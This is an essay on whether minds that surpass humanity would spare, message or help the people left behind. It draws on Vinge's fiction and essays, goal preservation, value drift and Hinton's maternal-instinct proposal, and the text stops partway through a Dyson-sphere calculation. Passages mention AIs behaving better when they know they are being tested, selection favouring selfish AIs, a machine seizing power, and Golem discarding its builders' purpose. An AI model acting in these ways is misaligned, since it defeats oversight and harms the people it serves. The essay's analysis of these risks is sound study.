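# Would advanced minds leave messages or help for those left behind after a singularity?

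## Who would be left behind, and what could be left for them

In writing about the far future of intelligence, the left behind are people who stay near present human ability after others have far surpassed it. Whether those others would leave them any knowledge, protection or help is a question for ethics and economics as much as for fiction. It is set out most plainly in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a novel by the American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1944–2024). Its characters wake on an Earth where everyone else has disappeared without leaving an explanation.

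The plot depends on the bobble, which the novelist Walton (2009) describes in *Murder in deep time* as an impenetrable mirrored sphere inside which time stands still. Whoever makes a bobble sets how long it will last, and nobody can open it early. People use bobbles for storage, protection and one-way trips into the future. In the twenty-third century, humans "suddenly and inexplicably vanished" (Kirkus Reviews, 1986), and only the people inside bobbles remain. They come out to find the cities abandoned and in ruins, according to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012). By the time of the main story, fifty million years later, even the ruins have gone. Fewer than two hundred survivors live in a town that Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple from the late twenty-second century, have built in the hope of starting humanity again.

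### Four explanations for an empty planet

The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a scholarly book on science fiction and transhumanism, lists the survivors' main theories about what happened as alien invasion, ecological collapse, nuclear war, and a change that carried humanity beyond anything they could recognise. Two astronauts among them, Della Lu and Tunc Blumenthal, favour the last. A speech makes the case roughly as follows. Almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, the source of progress. By mid-century they could probably have reached any goal that a person can state without contradiction. Fifty years after that there would still have been goals and striving, but the survivors could not have understood them. If so, the survivors are wrong to call the event "the Extinction".

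Readers disagree about whether Vinge settles the matter. The *Singularities* book and Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, both read him as ruling out the other theories. The 2012 blog essay points out that he never confirms the astronauts' view, and the TV Tropes page on *Marooned in Realtime* calls the cause "unknown and perhaps unknowable". Reading the matter as unsettled seems better, if only because the key speech includes the words "my guess".

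What does the missing message tell the survivors? Less than it first appears to, and something different for each theory.

People killed by a war or an ecological collapse may have no time to write to the far future, so the lack of a letter would not be surprising. But a disaster also leaves unintended traces, such as craters, ash and bodies. The people who came out of their bobbles early, while the ruins still stood, should have been able to interpret some of these, but they found nothing clear. That is evidence against a disaster, whether or not anyone looked for a letter.

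Aliens could have destroyed both the traces and any warning. This theory is hard to refute because sufficiently careful aliens are compatible with almost any evidence, but that also gives the survivors little reason to believe it. Invaders who wanted every human dead could have waited for the bobbles to burst, since they could not break them, yet nobody has attacked the survivors in fifty million years.

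If humanity went on to something higher, the silence is more puzzling, because those who left could have left a message. Early in the novel, the Korolevs work out to within a few thousand years when a bobble buried deep under Cambodia will burst. A civilisation well beyond theirs could presumably have worked out when each sleeper would emerge, yet it left nothing that the sleepers could find. The silence is therefore evidence against a departure by minds that cared about the sleepers, wanted to speak to them and knew how, but it is hardly any evidence against a departure by minds without those wishes.

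Two further clues in the novel are just as ambiguous. Lu has spent thousands of years exploring the galaxy and has found signs of other intelligent species, all of which vanished as humanity did. This makes a purely local accident unlikely, but it fits about equally well whether intelligent species always destroy themselves or always move on. The other clue comes from Blumenthal, who was the last of the survivors to leave ordinary time, in 2210. A Goodreads reviewer recalls that he worked for a small family firm making antimatter on the surface of the sun. The 2012 essay adds that another group, slightly more intelligent and only two years further on, found such projects boring. If interests change that fast, interest in a few hundred sleepers might not last either. But a group could find an engineering project boring and still care about people, and nothing Blumenthal saw shows that this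 one didn't.

The silence also has a literary reason, which is that superhuman characters are hard to write. Early in his career, Vinge sent the editor John W. Campbell a story about a superhumanly intelligent man, and Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who accepts this has to avoid portraying superhumans directly. SF Encyclopedia observes that authors who set stories after a singularity find it useful to choose unusual central characters with whom today's readers can empathise. Fiction therefore over-represents ordinary people who stayed and superior beings who keep out of sight. The novel can show what would have to be true for each theory to hold, but it is not evidence about which theory is likely.

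### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Vinge made the same argument in nonfiction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would come about through the creation of minds more intelligent than humans, which would then drive events, so human forecasts would stop working. He compared this change to the emergence of human intelligence. Most animals adapt only as fast as natural selection changes them, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that greater minds would outpace humans by a similar margin.

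The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he allowed that it might never come.

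He named four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Who gets left behind depends on the route. If people enhance themselves, some humans depart and others stay, and those who depart remember having been human. If the first advanced minds are machines, every human might be left behind.

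In 1965, before Vinge's essay, I. J. Good (1916–2009) described how this gap could open. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

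Good's argument implies that minds would keep improving, but not how fast. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, always stays under four years. If improvements instead become so much harder to find that each takes twice as long as the last, ten of them take 2,046 years. Good's premises allow both. Of the people who might be left behind, someone away on a four-year expedition would miss the entire process in the first case, while whole generations could argue over terms in the second.

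Vinge accepted Good's intelligence explosion but rejected the idea that the machine Good described would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The animal comparison also worried him because people treat animals in many ways, some of them very bad, and he thought human extinction might not be the most frightening outcome.

### Faster minds and better minds

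Vinge divided superhuman minds into two sorts. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs faster. The clearest case would be a sped-up upload, meaning a person's mind run as a computer program. (Uploading is also one guess about the vanished people in *Marooned in Realtime*. The *Singularities* book suggests that they may have turned themselves into software and beamed themselves into space.) "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better, not just faster. Vinge admitted that he could not say exactly what that would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

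Faster minds and better minds would relate differently to the people they left behind. At Vinge's figure of a millionfold difference in speed, one second of a person's talk would last about eleven and a half days for the faster mind, and a ten-minute conversation would last nineteen years. Conversation would severely test its patience, but a fast upload would still know what a letter is and what frightened people want to hear, so it could write them one good letter before it left. A better mind may have purposes that the people left behind have no words for, just as a dog has no words for a mortgage. It is therefore easier to imagine help coming from the fast kind of mind. Vinge complained that most speculation assumes this kind, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the better kind.

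Vinge wrote only briefly about his hopes for those who stayed. He asked readers to suppose that they could shape the Singularity and have their most extravagant wishes. Humans would become their own successors, and knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice they did. For those who remained unaltered, the goal would be "benign treatment", perhaps even to the point where the "stay-behinds" would appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. In fact they would command nothing, and their comfort would depend on the continuing goodwill of minds they could neither check nor replace. Vinge offered this as the best one could ask for, not as a forecast. A few lines later he wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind could keep for what it used to be. The closest he came to a reason for hope was a rule he remembered from Good, about treating inferiors as one would want to be treated by superiors.

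### Refusal, exclusion and absence

The term "stay-behinds" suggests people who could have gone but chose not to. They are only some of those left behind, and they barely appear in *Marooned in Realtime*.

Some people would refuse. They might distrust the procedure, object to it on religious grounds, or like their lives as they are. They would know what they were turning down and, at least at first, would know the people who accepted.

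Others would never be offered the chance. They might be unable to afford the process, their government might forbid it, or those who already had it might withhold it to avoid creating rivals. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself expected a shrinking share of humanity to do the truly productive work even before the Singularity.

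The survivors in the novel are left behind for a third reason: they were absent when the change happened. A criminal had trapped the main character, a detective named Wil Brierson, in a bobble. Two brothers went into stasis so their savings could earn interest, and when they came out there were no banks. Lu was on a long expedition in space. The hundred or so people under Cambodia belonged to a defeated regime, the Peace Authority, and had meant to hide for about fifty years. None of them had refused the change, and as far as the reader learns, nobody had shut them out of it.

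The reason people are left behind matters mainly because it affects what they can do about it. People who refuse or miss out are alive at the same time as those who are leaving, and share a language and often a family with them. They can ask for help, explain what they need, turn down what they do not want, and bargain over terms before the gap grows too wide. People who wake later can do none of this, so somebody has to think of them without being asked, guess what they will need and when, and put it where they will find it.

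People who were merely absent, such as someone who was asleep, would also have one less reason to worry than people who were excluded. If advanced minds had deliberately kept a group out, that would already be a bad sign about how they would treat the group afterwards.

The groups also change over generations. The children of people who refused did not refuse anything themselves, and their grandchildren would know the departed only from stories. If contact lapses, the refusers' descendants would be in much the same position as someone stepping out of a bobble, with nobody to ask and no memory of the terms. The people present at a departure would therefore do well to ask early for whatever they want for their great-grandchildren.

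### Sparing, a message and help

The departed might do three different things for those who stayed. They might spare them, leaving them the land, sunlight and safety they need but doing nothing more. They might leave a message, meaning information that needs no further action from the sender. Or they might give help, meaning continuing action such as protection, supplies, teaching or caretaker machines.

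*Marooned in Realtime* contains small versions of all three, though none comes from the minds that vanished. Its first chapter, included in the German edition *Gestrandet in der Realzeit* (Vinge, 2018), opens with a troop of fishing monkeys playing on a beach. The Korolevs are about to set off a huge series of explosions about fifteen hundred kilometres away, and Marta sends a drone with sirens and noise bombs to chase the monkeys inland. Brierson suspects that she has also picked the day and season to kill as few wild animals as possible. This is sparing, or very close to it, because Marta takes some trouble to keep her own project from destroying the animals but offers them nothing else. The monkeys flee in panic, and for all they can tell they are under attack, so creatures may be unable to recognise that someone is sparing them.

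In the novel, the message comes from Marta, who is left behind when someone tampers with the system that carries the colony forward in time and everybody else jumps ahead. She lives alone on the empty Earth for forty years. She tries to call for help by marking the planet's surface heavily enough for observation satellites to notice, but nobody comes. She also writes a diary, which according to TV Tropes runs to more than two million words. Because the killer is watching and would destroy any open accusation, she hides the decisive clue so well that only one reader can find it. He does so long after her death. The diary's advantage is that it needs no further effort from her, but it has to survive and reach a reader able to understand it, and she can't fix it if something goes wrong.

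The explosions that threatened the monkeys are part of a rescue. The Peace Authority's bobble lies about forty kilometres down, and when it bursts, molten rock will kill everyone inside. The Korolevs melt a way up through the crust with hundred-megaton bombs, releasing in a few seconds more energy than all of humanity's wars combined, so that the bobble can float to the surface. The people inside don't know they need rescuing. The Korolevs act mainly out of need, not affection. Yelén says another hundred people will make the colony just large enough to survive, and she goes ahead even though a fellow survivor protests that the sleepers are monsters who once planned to kill millions. A being can go to great lengths to help people it does not like if it needs them. It is much less clear what minds far beyond the Korolevs would need from anyone.

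These three gifts differ in how much they require of the giver and the receiver. Sparing requires no contact, so the people spared need not understand or agree to anything. It can even result from indifference, if the advanced minds have no use for the place where the others live. The Earth in the novel still has its forests, sea and sunlight. Those who left might have spared it out of kindness, or they might simply have wanted nothing there, and the survivors have no way to tell which. They received no message and no help that they could recognise.

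### What must hold for help to arrive

For a message or for help to reach the left behind, several things have to go right. They come down to eight questions.

1. Would advanced minds still care about people like the ones they came from?
2. Would sparing or helping those people cost little enough that they would do it?
3. If they did not care, would trade, law or the usefulness of the left behind give them another reason?
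4. Would they treat those below them well in the hope that minds above them would do the same?
5. If they had a reason to help, would they choose to make contact, or would they keep away?
6. Could the left behind understand what they received?
7. Would a message, or a machine left as a caretaker, last until someone needed it?
8. Would the left behind accept the help, and what would accepting it do to them?

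The first four questions are about motive, and they do not all need a yes. Concern, self-interest or a rule about how to treat inferiors would be enough, as long as it outweighed the drawbacks of helping. Even with a strong enough motive, help would reach people only if the advanced minds decided to make contact, used a form that people can understand and a means that lasts, and people accepted the help.

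A failure at any of these points looks much the same to those left behind. Minds that never cared send nothing, and neither do minds that care a great deal but think contact would be harmful. A message that nobody can read looks like a stain on a rock, and one that crumbled ten million years ago can't be distinguished from one that was never written. People who refuse help know that they refused it, but descendants who have lost the record will know only that no help is there.

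This is why silence is poor evidence about the character of those who left. Suppose each of the five conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones do. Help or a message then gets through about 33 per cent of the time, so silence is the more likely result even though each step was likely to succeed. If someone woke on an empty Earth, they might think it equally likely that humanity had died or departed, and be certain of silence if it had died. Finding no message should then lower their estimate of the chance of a departure only from 50 to about 40 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, the estimate would fall only to about 49 per cent. They could learn far more from a readable letter, since it could only exist if somebody had wanted to write it, decided to, and found a way to make it last.

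## Whether concern for earlier minds would survive

People who care about those they leave behind might no longer care after spending centuries enlarging and rebuilding themselves. Vinge raised this problem when discussing immortality. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a looped tape than a person. An immortal mind therefore has to grow, and once it has grown far beyond its beginnings, Vinge asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" It would still contain all of its old self, but only as a small part of something much larger.

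Vinge was asking about one mind and its own past, but those left behind are other people. Few adults still want what they wanted at six, but they look after six-year-olds. A mind could also keep every memory of human life and feel nothing for the humans still living it. Whether the later mind wants their lives to go well matters more to those left behind than whether it sees anything of itself in them.

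Vinge also speculated that once minds can copy and merge parts of themselves, there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Under such a rule, minds that exchange thoughts directly would count as close to one another, and people who can only talk would be among the most distant from them. He thought that much of what people value need never be lost, and his examples were knowledge, memory and thought, but not affection.

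### Why a mind might guard its values

The main reason to expect concern for earlier minds to last comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a goal-directed system would usually try to keep its goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling it goal-content integrity. A mind considering a change to itself has to judge the change by its current values, because it has no other standard.

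Suppose an upload wants the people of its home valley to be safe and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of keeping them safe. One redesign would make it more intelligent without changing its concern for them, which would raise the chance to 90 per cent. Another would make it more intelligent still but indifferent to them, and the chance would fall to 10 per cent. By the upload's present values, the second redesign is worse than no change, even though the resulting mind would not object to it. The upload therefore has a reason to change a great deal, as long as it keeps its concern.

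The argument that a mind would preserve its concern for people as it changes itself only works if it values their safety as an end in itself. If it protected them because they were useful, it would stop once they no longer were. The mind must also be able to foresee how a change would affect its values, and to refuse that change. Even then, Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for exceptions. For instance, a mind might alter its goals so that others who can inspect them would be more willing to cooperate with it.

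Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal held for its own sake. It counters the common intuition that a sufficiently brilliant mind would find people too trivial to bother with. A mind could understand people completely without thinking them unimportant, just as a vet understands a cat's illness far better than the cat does and usually still cares about the cat.

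Some philosophers would reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them. It is hard to tell whether this would benefit those left behind, because the truth might be that every person matters, or that special concern for one's own ancestors is a prejudice.

Even if both arguments are right, neither creates concern for earlier minds. Orthogonality is about what is possible, and it allows for brilliant minds that care only about paperclips. A mind that starts out indifferent to people has the same reason to preserve its values as a kind one does. Whether an advanced mind cares about earlier ones then depends on what it valued when it first became able to redesign itself, and on how reliably it can copy those values from one version to the next.

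### How concern could fade anyway

Value drift is a gradual change in what a mind or civilisation cares about as it alters itself or gives way to successors. It can happen even if nobody wants it to. If each redesign carries a 1 per cent chance of losing the concern for earlier minds unnoticed, that concern has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred redesigns and about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand. But if each redesign also halves the risk at the next one, because cleverer minds are better at checking their own work, the risks are 1 per cent, ½ per cent, ¼ per cent and so on. The chance of ever losing the concern then stays below 2 per cent, however many redesigns there are.

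It is unclear which of these is closer to the truth, and most of the disagreement about drift is over this question. A mind that still cares about earlier minds has a reason to put a lot of effort into checking itself for drift. But one failure is enough for that concern to be lost, because the resulting mind no longer sees anything to repair.

Some losses of concern would not look like failures even to a careful checker. Caring about people requires some idea of what a person is, and a mind that has learned to copy and merge itself might revise that idea. It might conclude that a complete recording of a village is the village. It could then believe it had kept its promise by carefully preserving the recording, even while the actual villagers went hungry.

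Concern can also fade from a society without any individual changing its mind. In a hypothetical society, 99 per cent of advanced minds care about those left behind and use a small share of their resources to help them. The other 1 per cent use none, and so multiply 1 per cent faster in each generation. The two groups would be equal in number after about 460 generations, and after another 460 the minds that care would be the 1 per cent. They would still exist, but whether so few could help enough would depend on the resources required.

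The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković gives a broader reason to expect human motives to disappear. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) mainly attacks the assumption that advanced civilisations would colonise the galaxy. Humans spread out, compete and raise children, he argued, because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. A postbiological society, such as one made up of uploads or robots, would have no genes to pass on and no kin selection. He illustrated this with the uploaded citizens of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who can copy themselves easily and face no real threat from their environment. In such a society, he wrote, the old biological imperatives, including the protection of infants, would become marginal "if not entirely extinct".

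That item matters here because tenderness towards the small and helpless is an obvious source of concern for people who have fallen far behind. But Ćirković is too quick to assume that a motive can't outlast the function that produced it. Couples who use contraception still want sex, and plenty of people with no children dote on a dog.

Ćirković's argument does show that selection would no longer maintain tenderness in a postbiological society. Fish that live in dark caves tend to lose their eyes over many generations, partly because blindness does them no harm there. A society that never thought about its tenderness might well lose it in the same way, but one that valued it would have the tools to maintain it and, because of goal preservation, a reason to do so. Ćirković's argument and Omohundro's are therefore easier to combine than they look.

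If Ćirković is right, posthumans would also lose some motives that those left behind have reason to fear, such as the urge to fill every available niche. But he does not apply his reasoning to every motive. Later in the same paper, he asks what right our posthuman descendants would have to disturb even simple life on other planets, and he counts this as a reason for them not to expand. If they would still have scruples about alien microbes, they could presumably have some about their own relatives. He does not explain why they would keep these scruples but stop caring for infants.

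### What nobody can know beforehand

The British philosopher David Roden doubts that anyone can settle such matters in advance. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) begins with what he calls the Wide Human, a network that includes people and the things they depend on and that depend on them, such as languages, cities, farm animals, machines and even toothbrushes. He defines a posthuman as a descendant of some part of this network that can function and reproduce outside it because of technical change. It might descend from people, software or both. He calls this split a disconnection and compares it to a new species branching off from an old one.

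This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like, and Roden thinks nobody can know in advance. He finds it plausible that any disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning it would result from a long process whose outcome nobody can infer from its starting state without letting it run. He gives the example of Boole and Frege's formal logic, which later shaped the syntax of programming languages. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted its global effects.

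If Roden is right, we cannot conclude that posthumans will care about people because their ancestors did, or because their designers meant them to. Ćirković wrote that the decline of biological motives "follows logically" from a postbiological transition, but if Roden is right, we cannot be confident of that either. Roden also sees no ground for saying in advance that people could never understand posthumans, though they might fail to understand a particular one. It is therefore also a mistake to assume that posthumans would be indifferent to people because they would be strange.

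Roden put more weight on values that humans might be unable to compare with their own in an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*. One of his examples is a being that does not experience itself as a subject that persists through time. Human ethics is mostly about beings whose lives can go well or badly for them, so it is unclear how it would apply to this one. It is also unclear what this being would make of an appeal from people who do have such lives.

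Roden's objection applies only partly to goal preservation, which is a conditional claim. It describes what a mind would do if it had final goals and controlled its own redesign, and it can hold even if nobody knows whether posthumans will be like that. But in one of Roden's scenarios, the condition might not be met. He suggests that minds sharing a rich, non-linguistic workspace might stop having beliefs and desires that a sentence can express. Such a mind could not want the valley to be safe. It might have something in place of concern, but we could not use Omohundro's argument to predict whether that would last.

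Roden's claim about emergence is only about what is plausible, and it seems much more convincing for some departures than for others. The people left behind would know least about the minds that had changed the most. An upload that faithfully copies somebody's brain but runs ten times faster should be fairly predictable for a while. Roden also allows that disconnection could be gradual, and slow compared with a human lifetime. In that case people could watch the departing minds' values change and make reasonable guesses about the next step.

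### What competition would favour

If nobody can predict an individual mind, it might still be possible to predict which kinds of mind would flourish. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that evolution would favour cooperative artificial minds. (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, in a galaxy that seems to have had ample time to produce other civilisations, there is no sign of any.)

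His basic case involves four foragers. One day, two find food and two find nothing. One of the lucky ones shares her food with one of the others, who survives. The other keeps everything, and his neighbour starves. When the luck later reverses, the woman who shared is fed in return and lives, but the man who kept everything has nobody left to feed him.

Sharing takes little from the giver in this example because of diminishing returns. Vallstrom defines these strictly, as returns that eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources put in. They are usually logarithmic, which means that going from one basket of food to two is worth as much as going from a thousand to two thousand, so someone with a thousand baskets hardly notices the loss of one. He infers that cooperation should increase as societies become richer and safer, other things being equal. He cites long declines in homicide,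 more tolerant attitudes in many countries, and a study in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. Artificial minds that vary, reproduce and succeed at different rates should come under the same pressure.

The argument has several weak steps. Evolution has to apply to these minds, which it might not if there were only one, or if they stopped reproducing. The human trend has to come from wealth itself and not from, say, particular laws and religions, and it has to continue far beyond any wealth that humans have had. Some of Vallstrom's own evidence also counts against his argument. In dictator games, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has no say, the share that people give away tends to fall as the sum gets larger. Advanced minds would be in a similar position to the player who decides when dealing with people who could neither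 reward nor punish them.

A more basic difference is that foragers benefit from feeding a neighbour who may have food next month, while the left behind could offer advanced minds little in return. Selection for cooperation could therefore make advanced minds very decent to one another without making them decent to anyone else. Vallstrom himself thinks super-AIs would gain more or less nothing from contacting humans. He expects that they would probably help if it took little effort and another super-AI or an old society asked them to, but that they would not try to intervene in everything. He adds that we would hardly fault them for not having helped the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals, which is a discouraging precedent for people who might one day be in the Neanderthals' position.

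*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also starts from variation, retention and differences in fitness, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that selection would favour selfish AIs. Among humans, evolution produced altruism partly through kinship and repaid favours, and AIs could have both with other AIs. The disagreement therefore matters less for those left behind than it first seems to, because both papers could be partly right if AIs cooperated among themselves and were selfish towards everybody else.

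Concern could also survive competition without being an advantage, as long as any disadvantage it brings is too small for competition to eliminate it. Vallstrom points out that nothing can keep multiplying exponentially in real space, because every new entity takes up room and has to travel further to find any. On a surface, numbers can grow only about as fast as the square of the time. If growth slows and resources are plentiful, competition may weaken too, and a tendency to look after people might persist because nobody is under enough pressure to exploit it.

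### Attachments that people bring and attachments that engineers install

Whether the advanced minds were once human matters more here than it has so far. Minds that were once human would start with very different goals from minds that were not, and goal preservation makes those starting goals decisive.

Enhanced people and uploads start out attached to their mothers, friends and home towns, so nobody needs to invent a way to make them care. These attachments may be too narrow, though. Love for a sister who stayed behind does not automatically extend to her descendants eight generations later, so it would have to widen before she died. Human values are also a tangle of habits, moods and loyalties, which makes them hard to write down and therefore hard to check after a redesign. And people bring their rivalries with them. Vinge warned that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, and he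 thought that a creature built from nothing might be much kinder than one based on "fang and talon".

An AI may have clearer goals and better tools for protecting them, but someone has to give it concern for earlier minds in the first place. So the minds most likely to start with that concern may be the worst at preserving it. Vinge was pessimistic about building strict rules into machines. He thought any rules strict enough to work would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favour the rivals. Concern differs from a rule because a mind that cares about people would use its full ability to help them, though it might still lose ground to a mind that devoted no resources to them.

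The best-known recent proposal for building concern into AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail and that developers should give it "maternal instincts" instead. Egan reported in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton added that most AIs with this instinct would not want to get rid of it, because they would not want people to die. He was describing a form of goal preservation, and by saying "most" he allowed that it might sometimes fail.

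Hinton returned to the idea at a later talk in Toronto. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said that AIs would have to care more about us than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code should be designed not to want to remove its care for people, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

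The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's maternal model was the wrong way to frame the matter, and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred to build collaborative relationships between humans and AI. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questioned whether a maternal instinct exists. She pointed out that many mothers do not bond with their babies at once, and that research has repeatedly found that the bond often develops over time. Hinton himself had mentioned that social pressure helps to keep mothers caring, and advanced minds might face no such pressure to care for humans.

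The comparison to a mother and baby also fits the left behind less well than it fits people who live alongside AI. A baby controls its mother by crying where she can hear it. People whose guardians had moved to another star, or had stopped listening, could not control them this way. The left behind would also need somebody's patience indefinitely, whereas a baby usually grows up within its carer's lifetime.

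*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) treats caring, in the broad sense of things mattering to someone, as morally neutral. A machine can care intensely about the wrong thing, or care for people in a way that makes them passive and weak. The second danger is part of a separate question about how help would affect those who accept it.

Nobody yet knows how to do what Hinton wants. He said in Las Vegas that the technical side was unclear to him, and when an interviewer asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really." In an interview the following month, Zhao (2025) reported his remark that evolution had put enormous effort into shaping maternal instincts, which is discouraging for engineers who have only a few years. Almost a year later, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still described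 the proposal as theoretical and noted that researchers had no reliable method. Checking the result would also be a problem. In Tenerife, Hinton warned that an AI that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which he called a "Volkswagen effect" after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

Other papers reverse the family roles and cast the AI as the child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) treats people as parents who would loosen their control over a growing AI in careful, negotiated steps. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, and tests whether care learned in childhood can last.

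His setting is a tiny simulation in which a few people get thirsty and ask for water. A small neural network, the child, neglects them if it doesn't serve them within two steps, but it can also earn reward from a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned. If two steps remain, the child should replace the water first, because continuing its own task would do no immediate harm but would leave too little time to help safely. A second network, the mother, supervises at first and then leaves.

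Balogh proves that if neither the child's reward nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, it learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes are labelled harmful. Care therefore has to come from outside its reward. Multiplying the reward for each action by a care score doesn't reliably prevent harm. If a harmless action has a care score of 1 and neglect has 0.2, neglect with a reward of 10 scores 2 and beats a harmless action with a reward of 1, so the child will choose neglect whenever the reward for it is large enough. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes harmful actions before the child compares rewards. He also accepts further learning only if the child can still recover the required judgements afterwards. With these protections, the networks said nothing harmful in 270 conversations and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

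Balogh's experiment shows that care can outlast both the teacher and a growing temptation, at least in a world small enough to check completely. But the veto and the test on further learning stay in place because the design protects them, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them. He also did not measure whether the child had become more capable than its mother. Advanced minds would control their own vetoes, so whether their concern survived would depend on a choice that his experiment does not cover.

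### A machine that falls silent and people who drift away

Two novels from the Soviet bloc portray advanced minds losing touch with humanity, one about a machine and the other about changed humans. *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, first appeared in part in 1973 and in full in 1981. It consists of lectures by a supercomputer, with an introduction and afterword by people who knew it. The American military builds Golem as a strategist, but it has no interest in strategy and turns to philosophy. It lectures to scholars on human evolution and its own nature, then stops speaking, and the people around it can only guess why.

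Golem's lectures are a gift of knowledge, so the story shows that minds can help without affection, at least for a time. But Golem never had a mother's concern for its listeners, so we can't infer from its silence whether such concern would fade. Golem's detachment depends on Lem's earlier assumption that sufficient intelligence causes a machine to shed the purpose its builders gave it. If Bostrom is right that intelligence and goals can vary independently, a machine could be as intelligent as Golem and remain a devoted strategist or nurse. Goal preservation would give it a reason to stay that way. A reader who finds Golem's detachment inevitable has probably already assumed that Bostrom is wrong, or that the builders failed to install the goal they intended.

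Lem also assumes that minds grow through stages separated by barriers, so a mind that reaches a higher stage may lose the ability to talk to those below. On that reading, Golem could fall silent without its values changing.

*The Time Wanderers* (1985–86), by the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, is closer to Vinge's question. An investigator, Toivo Glumov, looks for signs that aliens are secretly interfering with life on Earth. His search instead uncovers the Ludens, people who became far more capable than other humans after a rare hidden faculty was awakened in them. Most Ludens have lost interest in humanity, but a minority still feel tied to it, and one of these, Logovenko, explains the situation to the human leaders.

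Then Glumov turns out to have the faculty himself, and he is appalled. He writes that becoming a Luden would be worse than dying, because the people who love him would still have him, but as somebody they could not stand. This is the goal-preservation argument applied to a person, since he judges the change by what he values now and wants to refuse it. In the end he becomes a Luden anyway and disappears from the lives of the people close to him.

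In the novel, gaining the new ability also means becoming indifferent. Glumov can become a Luden or remain as he is, but nobody offers him a version of the change that keeps his love for his wife. Omohundro's argument depends on that third option. If advanced minds could choose their abilities and their attachments separately, someone like Glumov could go and still care. Otherwise, the people who cared most would have the strongest reason to stay behind, and those who left would disproportionately be people who didn't much mind losing touch.

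## What it would cost to spare or help the left behind

A civilisation that had lost nearly all its concern for the people it left behind could still look after them if this took almost none of its resources. Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and people use only a tiny part of the energy that reaches Earth. AI researchers have argued at length about whether needing so little would protect anyone. They mostly discuss a machine that has seized power, but much of the arithmetic would be the same for uploads or enhanced people with the same technology.

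### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

In 2024 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He supposed that they would build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures nearly all of its light. To spare Earth, they would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach it.

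The gap would be very small, because Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius d of about 150 million kilometres, and Earth blocks a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres. Dividing the disc's area by the sphere's area gives πr²/(4πd²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

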